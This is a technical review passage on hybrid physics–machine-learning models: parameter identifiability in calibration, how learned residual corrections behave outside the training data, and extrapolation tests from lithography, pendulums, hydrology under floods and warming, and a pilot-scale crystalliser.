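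This decomposition does not identify θₚ by itself. If someone replaces θₚ with another value θ′ and adds b(x)·(θ′ − θₚ) to α, the total stays the same. Li and Xiong therefore require ∫ α(x) dx = c, with the constant c chosen in advance. At θ = θₚ the parametric term vanishes, so the requirement amounts to

∫ (r(x) − f(x, θₚ)) dx = c

The analyst decides what the prior model's average error should be and picks the θ that produces it. The rule also requires that changing θ changes the average prediction. With several parameters, the analyst needs one region and one constant for each. The analyst cannot estimate c from the data, because if c were unknown, every θ would be allowed again.

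For the simple machine with efforts between 0 and 4, the default c = 0 gives β = 0.575. To get the true value of 0.65, the engineer would have to set c to about −0.60, which requires knowing that friction and similar losses average 0.15 units of work over that range. Someone who knew only that losses are small at low effort could require the correction to average zero just between 0 and 0.5, which would give β = 0.639. Li and Xiong recommend this kind of restriction when experts know where the model is more accurate. For a falling ball, they set c to a positive constant because air resistance slows the fall. They acknowledge that different constraints define θₚ differently, and that these definitions may not match the true physical value.

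Their first numerical example suits the default. The true function is 3x + sin 2πx for x between 0 and 1, and the prior model is θx. The sine term averages to zero, so c = 0 is exactly right, and with 31 measurements at the lower noise level the estimates of θ averaged 2.997. L2 calibration would give about 2.52, because the sine term is positive at small x and negative at large x, which lowers the fitted slope.

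### A more flexible version, and its simulations

The formula of 2022 assumes that the discrepancy changes in proportion to θ − θₚ, which fails when a simulator responds to its parameter in a strongly curved way. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (a different Li) add a third term:

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)·(θ − θₚ) + (θ − θₚ)²·w(x, θ)

The function w must average to zero over each region where the average of α is fixed, so that the extra term does not disturb the constraint. The priors on α, b and w are Gaussian processes, and the prior on θₚ is uniform over a permitted interval. The prediction at a new input is f(x, θₚ) + α(x), averaged over samples drawn from the posterior distribution.

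In their first simulation, reality is 2.5x + sin 2πx on the interval from 0 to 1, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. The simulator is θx + cos(πx)·[(θ − 2.5)² − 1/3], and the true θ is 2.5. The table shows the root-mean-square error in θ over 50 repetitions, calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Method | 11 measurements | 31 measurements | 61 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
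| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| L2 calibration | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Decomposition of 2022 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Bayesian version with third term | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The first two methods do not improve with more data. As a second simulation made the simulator's response to θ more curved, the error of the 2022 method rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Kennedy–O'Hagan ended at 0.02, and the new version stayed at about 0.01 or below. With two unknown parameters and 61 measurements, the new version had a joint error of 0.015, compared with 0.21 for the 2022 method and 0.55 for Kennedy–O'Hagan.

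The design of the simulations makes these small errors hard to interpret. In every simulation, the true parameter is the midpoint of the interval the method searches, so a procedure that ignored the data and returned the midpoint would have had no error. In all but the second, the simulator also contains a curved term whose turning point is at the true value, as (θ − 2.5)² does above. Runs of the simulator alone could therefore help locate the true value.

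A test of sensitivity to c raises the same doubt. The true θ is 2, and the correct value of c is −11/30. Working out the integral gives the unique solution θ = 2 − (c + 11/30)/2, which is 1.82 for c = 0 and 1.32 for c = 1. Yet the new method's estimates stayed close to 2 for all c from −1 to 1. Li and Xiong interpret this as robustness, but if the constraint identifies θ, the estimate should change with c. Something else must have kept it near 2, perhaps the prior distributions for the discrepancy terms. Users can't rely on that effect in an application where the true value isn't in the middle of the interval.

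### Mirrors for extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The application has no such built-in answer. Chip factories use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print circuits, and they steer it with mirrors made of many thin layers. Heat makes the layers diffuse into one another, which lowers the mirror's reflectance. Li and Xiong obtained 100 measurements from a Chinese lithography company on mirrors of molybdenum, silicon and boron nitride, and altered the data before publication for confidentiality. The inputs are the annealing temperature T, from 250 to 500 degrees, and the annealing time t. Their prior model for the reflectance is

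0.68·exp[−0.28·√t·exp{(T − 350)/120 − θ₁ − θ₂·(T − 350)/150}]

where θ₁ is the strength with which the boron nitride layers block diffusion, and θ₂ describes how diffusion responds to temperature. The formula leaves out roughness, uneven deposition, shifts in the temperature at which damage begins, and sudden structural changes as stress is released.

The parameter θ₂ matters more at higher temperatures. An error of 0.1 in it changes the inner exponent by about 0.03 at 400 degrees and by 0.1 at 500. Li and Xiong trained each method on the samples at or below 400 degrees and tested it on the hotter ones. Experiments at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples, so a model that extrapolates would be useful. The table includes Bayesian projected calibration, which estimates the same target as L2 calibration. Coverage is the share of test measurements inside the method's 90 per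 cent prediction interval.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 0.0244 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal process | 0.0232 | 0.0197 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.1132 | 0.1075 | 0% |
| Bayesian decomposition without third term | 0.0276 | 0.0222 | 100% |
| Bayesian version with third term | 0.0109 | 0.0095 | 100% |

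The new version's root-mean-square error was less than half that of the next best method. Projected calibration and the orthogonal process both gave narrow posterior distributions for θ₁ and θ₂ but had poor coverage, so narrowness did not indicate reliability. Kennedy–O'Hagan gave nearly flat distributions, and its wide prediction intervals had much better coverage.

Nobody knows the true θ₁ and θ₂ in the mirror test, so it can't establish that recovering the physical parameters is why Li and Xiong's method extrapolates well. They offer the good extrapolation as indirect evidence that they recovered the parameters, so using the recovery to explain the extrapolation would be circular. They suggest that projected calibration failed because of its L2 target, but Plumlee's rule has the same target and its error was about a fifth of projected calibration's, so other parts of the methods must matter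 too. The test also covers only one material system and one division of the data.

### When the true parameter helps

A short decomposition separates the two sources of error outside the training range. Reality is r(x) = f(x, θₚ) + α(x), so a hybrid model with parameter θ and learned correction δ̂ has the error

[f(x, θ) − f(x, θₚ)] + [δ̂(x) − α(x)]

The correct θ removes the first bracket. The second remains, and it equals −α(x) where the learned correction has faded to zero. A wrong θ can make the total worse or cancel part of α.

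Li and Xiong tested extrapolation on their first simulated example, training on x from 0 to 1 and predicting from −1 to 2. Their method stayed closer to reality than L2 calibration did. Here α is sin 2πx + cos(πx)/3, whose absolute value never exceeds 4/3 for any x. L2 calibration gives a θ near 1.7, and the resulting error in the slope grows with x. At x = 2 the correct answer is 5, while the prior model alone gives 4.67 with the true parameter and about 3.7 with the L2 one.

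The comparison gave the opposite result for the simple machine, because its losses, and so α, grow without limit as effort increases. The true parameter is the better choice for extrapolation when α stays small compared with the error from a wrong parameter. Measurements inside the training range cannot show whether α stays that small outside it.

An expert has to make that judgement and supply the assumptions that fix the split. For L2 calibration and the orthogonal process, somebody chooses the region and decides that all errors in it count equally. Kuang and Lin's residuals depend on an engineer's idea of which patterns the physics can't produce. In the meta-learning method, somebody has to know which recordings belong to the same system. In the mirror study, the analysts had no information about the average errors, so they set them to zero when estimating the parameters. Roughness, which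 the formula omits, would normally lower the reflectance, and its effect would not average out. The 2026 test could check the predictions only because the company had already heated some samples above 400 degrees.

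## What the correction returns where there are no data

Fixing θ determines the prior model's predictions outside the training range, but not what the residual adds to them. No data constrain the residual there, so its values depend on the type of function the engineer chose to represent it.

### How different functions continue past the data

A residual modelled by a Gaussian process usually fades to its mean of zero far from the data, leaving only the fallback. This happens with the common covariance function, or kernel, from the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. That kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two inputs, and its parameter φ sets how soon the residual fades. With φ = 1, the covariance drops to 2 per cent of its maximum at a distance of 2, and with φ = 0.01 at a distance of 20. With a periodic kernel, which is also stationary, the residual repeats the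 learned pattern forever, and with a linear kernel it continues in a straight line.

A ReLU network also continues in straight lines. Each of its units returns the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Along any straight path away from the data, the slope stops changing after the last kink. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, and concluded that these networks do not extrapolate most nonlinear functions.

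*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Both findings can hold if the final slope is near zero. For a residual trained on squared error, the constant would be the prior model's average error on the training data.

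Tanh units level off at −1 and 1, so a network built from them flattens out. Its final value may differ from its value at the edge of the data, where some units may still be changing. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, splits the inputs at thresholds and returns a fixed number for each region, so its output stays constant beyond the outermost threshold. A polynomial correction grows without limit because its highest power eventually dominates.

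### The simple machine at an effort of 20

Suppose an engineer has measured the simple machine, which loses a growing share of its work to friction, at efforts from 0 to 4. The prior model is 0.65x, where 0.65 is the true value of β. At an effort of x = 20, it predicts 13 units of work, but the machine delivers 6.5. The predictions in the table follow from the formulas and are not taken from O'Hagan or any other published study.

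| Residual beyond x = 4 | Typical source | Prediction at x = 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades to zero (fallback) | Gaussian process | 13.00 | +6.50 |
| Stays at −0.433 | Tree ensemble, saturated tanh network | 12.57 | +6.07 |
| Straight line with slope −0.199 | ReLU network | 9.39 | +2.89 |
| −0.0271x² | Quadratic polynomial | 2.17 | −4.33 |

The last three residuals all equal the true discrepancy, −0.433, at x = 4, so measurements at the edge of the training range do not distinguish them. The fallback alone is off by 0.433 there, although a Gaussian process would match the data at that point and decay only beyond it.

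The quadratic stays within about 0.011 of the true discrepancy throughout the training range, but it implies that the machine will deliver no work at an effort of 24. Another quadratic, which matches the value, slope and curvature of the discrepancy at x = 4, gives 4.57 at x = 20. Choosing a quadratic therefore does not determine the prediction where there are no data.

The straight line does best here, partly by luck. The true discrepancy keeps getting steeper, because the machine's output levels off at 13 as effort increases. At x = 100 the straight line would give about 45, while the machine would produce about 11. The prediction is also sensitive to the slope at the edge of the data. If the slope of the network's last piece were too flat by 0.05, the prediction at x = 20 would rise by another 0.8.

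In this example, fading to zero gives the worst prediction in the table, twice the true output, although it looks cautious because the hybrid model then does no worse than its prior model. The Gaussian process's error bars may be too narrow to reveal the error. Far from the data, its standard deviation returns to τ, the typical size of the discrepancy. An engineer who judged τ from the training data, where the discrepancy never exceeds 0.433, would have little reason to allow for one of 6.5.

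For other systems, letting the correction fade to zero is the better choice, but it is safe only where the prior model is good by itself. In Li and Xiong's 2022 example, the true function is 3x + sin 2πx for x between 0 and 1. Suppose the same formula holds up to x = 2 and the prior model is 3x. At x = 1 the sine term is zero but rising with a slope of 2π, so extending the residual in a straight line would give a prediction of 12.28 at x = 2. The prior model alone gives 6, which is exactly right, and it is never off by more than 1 between x = 1 and x = 2.

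### Bounding the correction

An engineer who distrusts the residual can cap it, for instance by passing a network's output g(x) through

δ̂(x) = B·tanh(g(x))

which always lies between −B and B. The hybrid model then stays within B of the prior model for every input. If the prior model's error at some input is at most A, the hybrid model's error there is at most A + B.

Capping the size of the correction at B limits the damage a bad residual can do, but it can't make up for a bad prior model. For the simple machine, B has to be at least 0.433 to fit the training data. With B = 0.5, the prediction at x = 20 must lie between 12.5 and 13.5, which excludes the true value. Raising B to 6.5 would allow the true value, but it would also allow any prediction from −3.9 to 9.1 at x = 4.

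A cap proportional to the prior model's output does slightly better. Losses are about 17 per cent of that output at x = 4 and 50 per cent at x = 20, so a cap of 20 per cent would fit the data and allow predictions down to 10.4. A novelty detector that switches the residual off for unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness as fading, since it leaves only the fallback.

### Penalising its size

A penalty discourages large residuals during training but does not forbid them. Suppose an engineer freezes the prior model and minimises (d − c)² + λc² at each training point, where d is the gap between the measurement and the prior model's prediction, and c is the residual. The solution is c = d/(1 + λ), so with λ = 0.1 about 9 per cent of the gap remains uncorrected even where there are data.

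APHYNITY avoids this loss by still requiring its residual to fit the data. Within the training range, its penalty therefore affects only the choice of θ. The penalty is also averaged over the training data, so it cannot keep the residual small elsewhere.

Penalising the network's weights has a more direct effect on extrapolation. Smaller weights limit the slope of a ReLU network, and therefore how fast the hybrid model can move away from the prior model. However, *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes weight penalties as ineffective for estimating θ. Penalising the size of the residual suits additive models, but has no obvious equivalent when the network takes the prior model's output as its input.

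Takeishi's alternative is to look for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly raise the error. Each training step has three parts:

1. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error.
2. Calculate the gradient at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and use this gradient to update both them and θ.

The reasoning is that a wrong θ can fit the data only if the network's weights are finely tuned to compensate, and such tuning gives a sharp minimum. The method does not shift θ in the first part, because if the error barely changed with θ, the data would hardly determine θ. Takeishi reports that experiments support the method for estimating parameters, but adds that it is not guaranteed to help in every setting and that the correct parameter does not necessarily give the best generalisation.

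*Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis, 2025) builds the preference for small corrections into the training objective. It uses optimal transport to seek the map that turns simulated trajectories into realistic ones with the least total change. Training doesn't require each simulation to be matched to an observation. On a pendulum, the version with physics inside the map had a normalised error of 0.0096, compared with 0.0887 for a network alone. However, a hybrid model trained by an adversarial method, with no rule of least change, reached 0.0143 on the pendulum and did about as well as the optimal-transport hybrid on two other systems. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from including the physics. These tests also used the same distributions of parameters and starting conditions as training, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation.

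Even a penalised residual that fits well can predict badly from new starting conditions, as Ye and colleagues found with their pendulums. The same happened in a simulation of a substance that drifts and spreads. The hybrid autoencoder penalises the difference between the full model and a version with the network disabled, but its prediction error was still about 17 times its reconstruction error, although the physical parameters were the same in both tasks.

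### Expert augmentation

Changing the parameters makes prediction harder still. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, study models that each cover many systems, as Ye and colleagues do. An encoder infers each system's physical parameters and the correction's latent variables from the start of a recording, and the hybrid model uses them to predict the rest.

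The equation for a frictionless pendulum holds at any natural frequency, but the encoder has seen only the frequencies in its training data. Given a slower pendulum, it may infer the wrong frequency and so put the wrong number into a valid equation. Expert augmentation gives the encoder examples outside its training range, which the hybrid model itself generates:

1. Train the encoder and the correction together, using an existing method such as APHYNITY or the hybrid autoencoder.
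2. Ask experts for a range of physical parameters that covers both the training cases and those expected later.
3. For each real recording, keep the correction's hidden numbers as the encoder inferred them, draw new physical parameters from the wider range, and simulate a new recording.
4. Freeze the correction and retrain only the encoder on the real and simulated recordings. Because the simulated recordings have known physical parameters, the training can also reward the encoder for recovering them.

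The method therefore trains the encoder to recognise new parameter values but adds no information about the discrepancy, because the simulated recordings contain the same errors as the frozen correction. For the simple machine, an engineer could simulate thousands of cases with different values of β without learning anything about friction at an effort of 20.

Wehenkel and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that the prior model remains valid over the wider range and that the learned correction is exact there. They call the second assumption strong, since the correction is learned only from training data. They argue that an additive correction will still work with new physical parameters if the additive form is right and the correction's inputs stay within the range seen in training.

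The method was tested on three simulated systems. The first was a pendulum, with natural frequencies from 1.5 to 3.1 in training and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the test. The encoder saw the first 5 seconds of each recording, and the model predicted the next 15. The prior model left out damping. The second system was an electrical circuit, and its prior model left out resistance. The test used larger inductances than training did, and its capacitances extended beyond the training range. In the third system, two substances diffuse and react on a 32-by-32 grid, and the prior model covered only the diffusion.

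The table shows the natural logarithm of the squared error on the test systems, averaged over ten runs. Lower values are better, and a drop of 1 divides the squared error by about 2.7.

| | APHYNITY | APHYNITY, augmented | Hybrid autoencoder | Hybrid autoencoder, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| Electrical circuit | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 1.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 | −3.5 |

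Augmentation reduced the pendulum error by a factor of about 11 for APHYNITY and 7 for the hybrid autoencoder. For the reaction-diffusion system, the factors were about 50 and 80, respectively. On both systems, augmented APHYNITY was at least as accurate outside the training range as the original version was inside it, where the original scored −2.7 and −2.9.

The pendulum test hardly required the correction to extrapolate, though. A slower pendulum released from rest at the same angles swings through the same positions at lower speeds, so the network that corrects for damping received inputs like those in its training data, and only the encoder had to handle something new.

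The circuit gave much weaker results. APHYNITY scored −6.3 inside the training range, so its error outside was about 27 times as large, even with augmentation. The hybrid autoencoder's predictions did not improve, although its estimates of the physical parameters did. Wehenkel and colleagues attribute the weak results to parameters that are hard to identify, which would make the learned model inexact. Another reason may be that step 3 draws a new capacitance but keeps the correction inferred for the old one. The right correction changes with the capacitance, because they write the missing term as the resistance divided by the capacitance, times the current.

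In a further test, they changed the damping, which the prior model leaves out. They trained on pendulums with damping factors from 0 to 0.3 and tested on factors from 0.3 to 0.6, while also changing the natural frequency. The augmented models still did much better than the originals, but their advantage shrank as the damping moved further from the training range.

They also used the videos of a real double pendulum, which slows down over each 40-second run. They trained on the last 16 seconds, when it moves slowly, and tested on the first 12, when it moves fast. The prior model was the frictionless equation, and the encoder inferred the starting speeds of the two arms from a tenth of a second of motion. Augmentation improved both methods' predictions on the test clips. It cut APHYNITY's error in the starting speeds by up to half, but slightly worsened its fit to the training clips. The hybrid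 autoencoder became numerically unstable during training, so they applied augmentation to an earlier version.

This is a harder test for the correction, because the motion was faster than any its training data contained. But Wehenkel and colleagues chose the range of simulated speeds from the distribution of speeds in all the clips, including the test clips. In the simulated experiments too, the wider range covered the test systems by design. An engineer who doesn't know what conditions to expect can't choose the range this way. If the range is too narrow, the method is not justified for the cases left out, and if it is too wide, the encoder uses capacity on cases that never occur. Covering the range densely also becomes impractical when there are many physical parameters.

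Augmentation helped even when the correction was inexact. Wehenkel and colleagues applied it to the double pendulum before the correction had finished training, and the gap between training and test error still narrowed. They suggest that imperfect simulated recordings can resemble the test cases more closely than the original training data do.

No independent test of expert augmentation seems to have appeared since. Singh and colleagues cite it but designed their method to work without augmentation. Ye and colleagues used the same double-pendulum videos but compared their meta-learning version only with the original forms of APHYNITY and the hybrid autoencoder, so whether it would also beat the augmented forms is unknown.

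## Tests on unseen conditions in hydrology and process engineering

The pendulum and circuit experiments mostly used simulated data, so the researchers knew the true answer and could choose how far outside the training range to test. Hydrologists and process engineers usually have only measurements. To test extrapolation, they withhold a whole regime, such as every year with a large flood, train on the rest, and compare the model's predictions with the withheld measurements.

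### Why random splits hide failures

The more common test holds out measurements picked at random. River flow usually changes little from one day to the next. If an engineer holds out a random fifth of the days, about 96 per cent of the held-out days (1 − 0.2²) have at least one neighbouring day in the training data, so a model that interpolates between neighbours will score well. That score is very little evidence of how well the model would predict a flood larger than any in the record. The quadratic correction for the simple machine would also pass a test on randomly held-out measurements up to an effort of 4, despite its large error at an effort of 20.

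Factory batches add another problem. Suppose each batch has its own quirk, perhaps from the way an operator adjusted the steam, which shifts all its readings by a random amount with variance s_b². Each reading also has independent noise with variance s_r². If the batches differ enough in their inputs, a flexible correction can learn the shift of every batch in the training data. Its expected squared error is then:

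- about s_r² on held-out readings from the same batches;
- at least s_b² + s_r² on a new batch, whose shift nobody could have known.

A random split measures the smaller number, although the engineer will use the model on new batches.

### Hybrids that set parameters instead of adding a residual

The best-known hydrological hybrids have no residual. Their prior model is usually HBV, a Swedish rainfall–runoff model that represents a river's catchment (the land that drains into it) as a set of buckets for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. In simplified form, each bucket obeys

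dS/dt = P − E − k·S

where S is the stored water, P the inflow from rain or melting snow, E the evaporation, and k·S the outflow. The parameter k sets how fast the bucket drains. Hydrologists normally calibrate such parameters separately for each river.

In the hybrid, a neural network sets the physical model's parameters, θ, from the weather and the catchment's characteristics. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information forward through a time series. This suits rivers because snow and soil hold water for months. The prediction has the serial form f(x, θ(x)), so the model conserves water for any θ.

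This kind of hybrid has no residual, so it has no fallback. The discrepancy also remains, because the network can learn odd parameter values that compensate for missing physics. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*. In *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) compared fixed parameters with time-varying ones across 531 US catchments. They report that simpler designs predict equally well and that the time-varying parameters do not represent physical processes.

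Tests of these hybrids therefore show how much a physical structure helps outside the training range, but they provide only indirect evidence about how an added residual behaves there.

### Withholding the largest floods

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used 34 years of daily records from 531 US catchments. For each river they estimated the 5-year flood, the flow it exceeds in one year out of five on average. They trained the models on years that stayed below this threshold and tested them on years that exceeded it. They also discarded a year between neighbouring training and test periods, because the LSTM reads 365 days of weather at a time and could otherwise have read test data during training. This left 9,489 catchment-years for training and 3,429 for testing.

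The hybrid followed a design that Feng and colleagues published in 2022. One LSTM sets 210 parameters for 16 parallel copies of HBV and for the routing of their averaged flow to the river gauge. In each copy, two parameters change from day to day. The baselines were an LSTM that predicts flow directly and an ordinary HBV model calibrated separately for each catchment.

Hydrologists often score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

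NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the flow from its mean)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean flow scores 0. Over the whole test period, the median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. These scores only partly measure extrapolation, because even a year with a great flood consists mostly of days with ordinary flow.

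Acuña Espinoza and colleagues measured the percentage error at 17,580 individual flow peaks and grouped the peaks by rarity. The LSTM was slightly better than the hybrid and HBV for peaks up to the 25-year flood. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid performed about equally. Beyond the 100-year flood, all three models performed about equally, with errors close to 60 per cent. Training with different random starting weights changed the results by more than the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid.

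The models failed for different reasons. An LSTM cannot predict a flow above a fixed ceiling, whatever the weather, because its last layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of internal values that lie between −1 and 1. The ceiling is that constant plus the sum of the absolute weights. In this experiment it was 83.9 millimetres a day (the depth of water if the flow were spread over the catchment), and the LSTM's highest prediction was 78.9. In a cluster of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above the ceiling. The hybrid did better than the LSTM there because its buckets have no upper limit and water that enters them has to come out somewhere.

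The hybrid also underestimated the most extreme floods. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined four of the largest. In two of them, enough rain had fallen to account for the flood, but HBV has no fast channel for surface runoff, so its buckets smoothed out the peak. The network could have compensated through the parameter that controls how much rain passes to the lower buckets. During intense storms, however, this parameter reached the limit of its allowed range, which restricted the network's correction in the same way as a cap on a residual.

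In the other two floods, both in Oregon, the gauges had recorded less rain than the river discharged. Either the rain measurements were too low or old snow was melting in a way HBV does not reproduce. In both cases, a model that conserves water would have too little water to predict the flood.

In 2022, Frame and colleagues showed on the same 531 catchments that LSTMs predicted floods beyond their training data better than process-based models did, contrary to the common belief that purely learned models extrapolate worse. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues later found the same for most peaks, and found no strong evidence that a hybrid extrapolates better than an LSTM overall.

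The test is also easier than it sounds for the two models trained on all catchments at once. Each river has its own threshold, so a 100-year flood in a dry catchment may be smaller, in millimetres a day, than an ordinary flood in the training data from a wet catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues intended the split as a stress test, and they point out that nobody would leave the largest floods out of training in practice.

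### Withholding the warmer decades

In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested the same hybrid design on a warmer climate. They trained it on data from 1960 to 1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps, and tested it on data from 2000 to 2023. The later period was 1.4 °C warmer in the median catchment, and the five warmest years in each catchment were 2.0 °C warmer.

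The researchers withheld catchments as well as years, so the LSTM and the hybrid predicted each catchment's flow using networks trained without it. HBV has to be calibrated on a river's own measurements, so to treat each catchment as unseen in the main comparison, they used parameters from the ten most similar catchments. They also ran HBV with parameters calibrated on the catchment itself. The table gives median Nash–Sutcliffe scores.

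| | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HBV, calibrated on the catchment | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The LSTM was the most accurate model in every period by this score. The title's claim is based instead on the change in accuracy between the cold period and the warm ones. Bohl and colleagues measured this mainly with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and bias. The LSTM's median fell from 0.76 in the cold period to 0.69 in the warmest years, while the hybrid's fell less, from 0.72 to the same 0.69.

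The comparison with process-based models supports the title's claim less well. HBV with borrowed parameters lost about as much accuracy as the hybrid, and the difference was not statistically significant. HBV calibrated on the catchment lost more, but its starting score, for 1960–1990, was inflated because it was measured on the calibration data. The hybrid's advantage over HBV was its much greater accuracy in catchments without measurements.

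A small loss of accuracy also doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since one that always predicted a river's long-term mean flow would start with accuracy near zero and have little to lose. A more informative test is whether the models got the effect of warming right. Measured mean flow in the median catchment was 4.6 per cent lower in 2000–2023 than in 1960–1990. The LSTM simulated a decline of 8.5 per cent, the hybrid 7.6 and HBV 5.0. In the warmest years the measured decline was 9.4 per cent, while the LSTM simulated 12.6, the hybrid 10.1 and HBV 7.4. The hybrid was closest in the warmest years, but over the full later period it overstated the decline nearly as much as the LSTM did.

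The hybrid's advantage was clearest at high flows. On days when a river's flow was in its top 1 per cent, the LSTM underestimated it by 8 per cent in the cold period and by 13 to 14 per cent in the warmest years. The hybrid underestimated it by about 12 per cent in the cold period and 11 per cent in the warmest years.

In catchments where more than 30 per cent of precipitation fell as snow, the hybrid's advantage disappeared. All three models lost a similar amount of accuracy from the cold period to the warm one, and the LSTM remained the most accurate. HBV calculates melting from air temperature alone. The hybrid's snowpack held 24 per cent less water than in separate snow datasets for Switzerland and Austria in the cold period, and 33 per cent less in the warmest years. HBV's shortfall grew from 22 to 37 per cent. Gauges tend to miss part of the snowfall, and an LSTM can learn to correct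 for this, whereas the buckets use the input precipitation unchanged.

### Warming beyond anything measured

This kind of test depends on warming that has already happened, so it could cover a rise of at most 2 °C. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) added 4 °C to the temperatures in historical weather records and left precipitation unchanged. Nobody has measured how rivers respond to these conditions, so they judged the models by whether their predictions were physically plausible.

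The test used 212 catchments around the Great Lakes and relied on potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that the air and plants would draw from the land if supply were unlimited. Some formulas estimate it from temperature, and others from the energy available at the surface. Both kinds give similar results for the past, because hot seasons are also sunny, but under warming the temperature formulas overestimate water loss. A model that had learned how evaporation works should therefore predict less water loss under warming with the energy-based estimate than with the temperature-based one.

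The three process-based models predicted median declines in mean flow of 17 to 25 per cent with the temperature formula and 6 to 9 per cent with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a 20 per cent decline even with the energy formula. Wi and Steinschneider conclude that the LSTM had learned the historical correlation between temperature and water loss and applied it to a climate where it no longer holds.

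They then built physics into the network's structure. An LSTM that conserves mass still responded similarly to both formulas. A version that also ties evaporation to potential evapotranspiration responded differently to the two, much as the process-based models did. Conserving mass was not enough because a model can conserve water and still overestimate how much evaporates.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem either. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them warmer than the Great Lakes, still predicted a 25 per cent decline, though its predictions were more stable when several weather inputs changed together.

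Two years earlier, Wi and Steinschneider had tested another hybrid, in which an LSTM receives the output of a process-based model as an additional input. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted more runoff under warming, which is implausible when precipitation stays the same. The extra input removed some of these errors, but how well it worked depended on the process-based model. The same design had improved predictions of recorded flows in an earlier test on 531 US catchments, most of all where the process-based model alone had failed completely. The design is therefore useful for filling gaps in a record, but a poor process-based model gives the LSTM little reliable information about a new climate.

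The results also count against trusting every process-based model outside the conditions in the data. With the temperature formula, those models matched historical flows about as well as with the energy formula, but they predicted losses more than twice as large. The temperature formula is an empirical fit to past climates, even though the model containing it looks physical. In later work by Bohl and colleagues, an LSTM also overstated the drying relative to measured flows, which supports the concern about LSTMs in a milder form.

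### Withholding whole batches of a crystalliser

*Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) tests how a learned correction extrapolates. The data come from a tank at the Technical University of Denmark in which students boil water off a citric acid solution under vacuum until crystals form. Operators adjust steam, vacuum and stirring during each batch to stop the tank from foaming over, so no two batches follow the same course.

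The prior model has one balance for mass and one for heat. Its evaporation rate is

r = k·(p_sat(T)·w − p_vessel)

where T is the temperature, w the fraction of water molecules in the solution, p_sat the vapour pressure of pure water, p_vessel the pressure in the tank and k a fitted constant. A second formula makes the heat input proportional to the temperature difference between the steam and the liquid. Both formulas receive a multiplicative correction that depends on T and w and is either a linear function or a small neural network with at most two hidden layers.

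Two other hybrids learn different parts of the model. One replaces the vapour-pressure curve and the relation between steam pressure and temperature with learned polynomials. The other uses a network to calculate the whole evaporation rate and heat input. Villumsen and colleagues call the second fully data-driven, but it keeps the two balances, much like Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor model.

With only seven batches, they tested the models as follows:

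1. Set one batch aside.
2. For networks, choose the size and other settings by training on five of the remaining six batches and checking on the sixth, with each of the six taking a turn.
3. Retrain on all six and predict the course of the batch set aside from its starting conditions.
4. Repeat until every batch has been the one set aside.

Steps 2 and 3 are kept separate because the best of many candidate models scores well partly by luck. If the same batch were used to choose the model and to test it, the test score would overstate the model's accuracy. Varma and Simon demonstrated this bias in 2006.

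The table gives the average loss multiplied by 100. The loss combines the errors in temperature and mass. The last column is the standard deviation across the withheld batches.

| Model | Training loss | Loss on withheld batches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model alone | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Network for the whole terms | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |
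| Learned polynomials inside the formulas | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |

The network that learned the whole terms had the lowest training loss, and the neural correction's loss was marginally lower than the linear correction's. The order reversed on withheld batches. The linear correction's loss hardly changed, while the whole-term network's loss more than doubled.

The neural correction still beat the prior model by about a third on average. It is risky because its spread was three times that of the linear correction, due to large errors on certain batches, and an operator running a single batch can't rely on the average over seven. The spread also makes the gap between the linear and neural averages uncertain. The gap is 0.39, while the standard error of the neural average is about 0.74 if the seven results are treated as independent.

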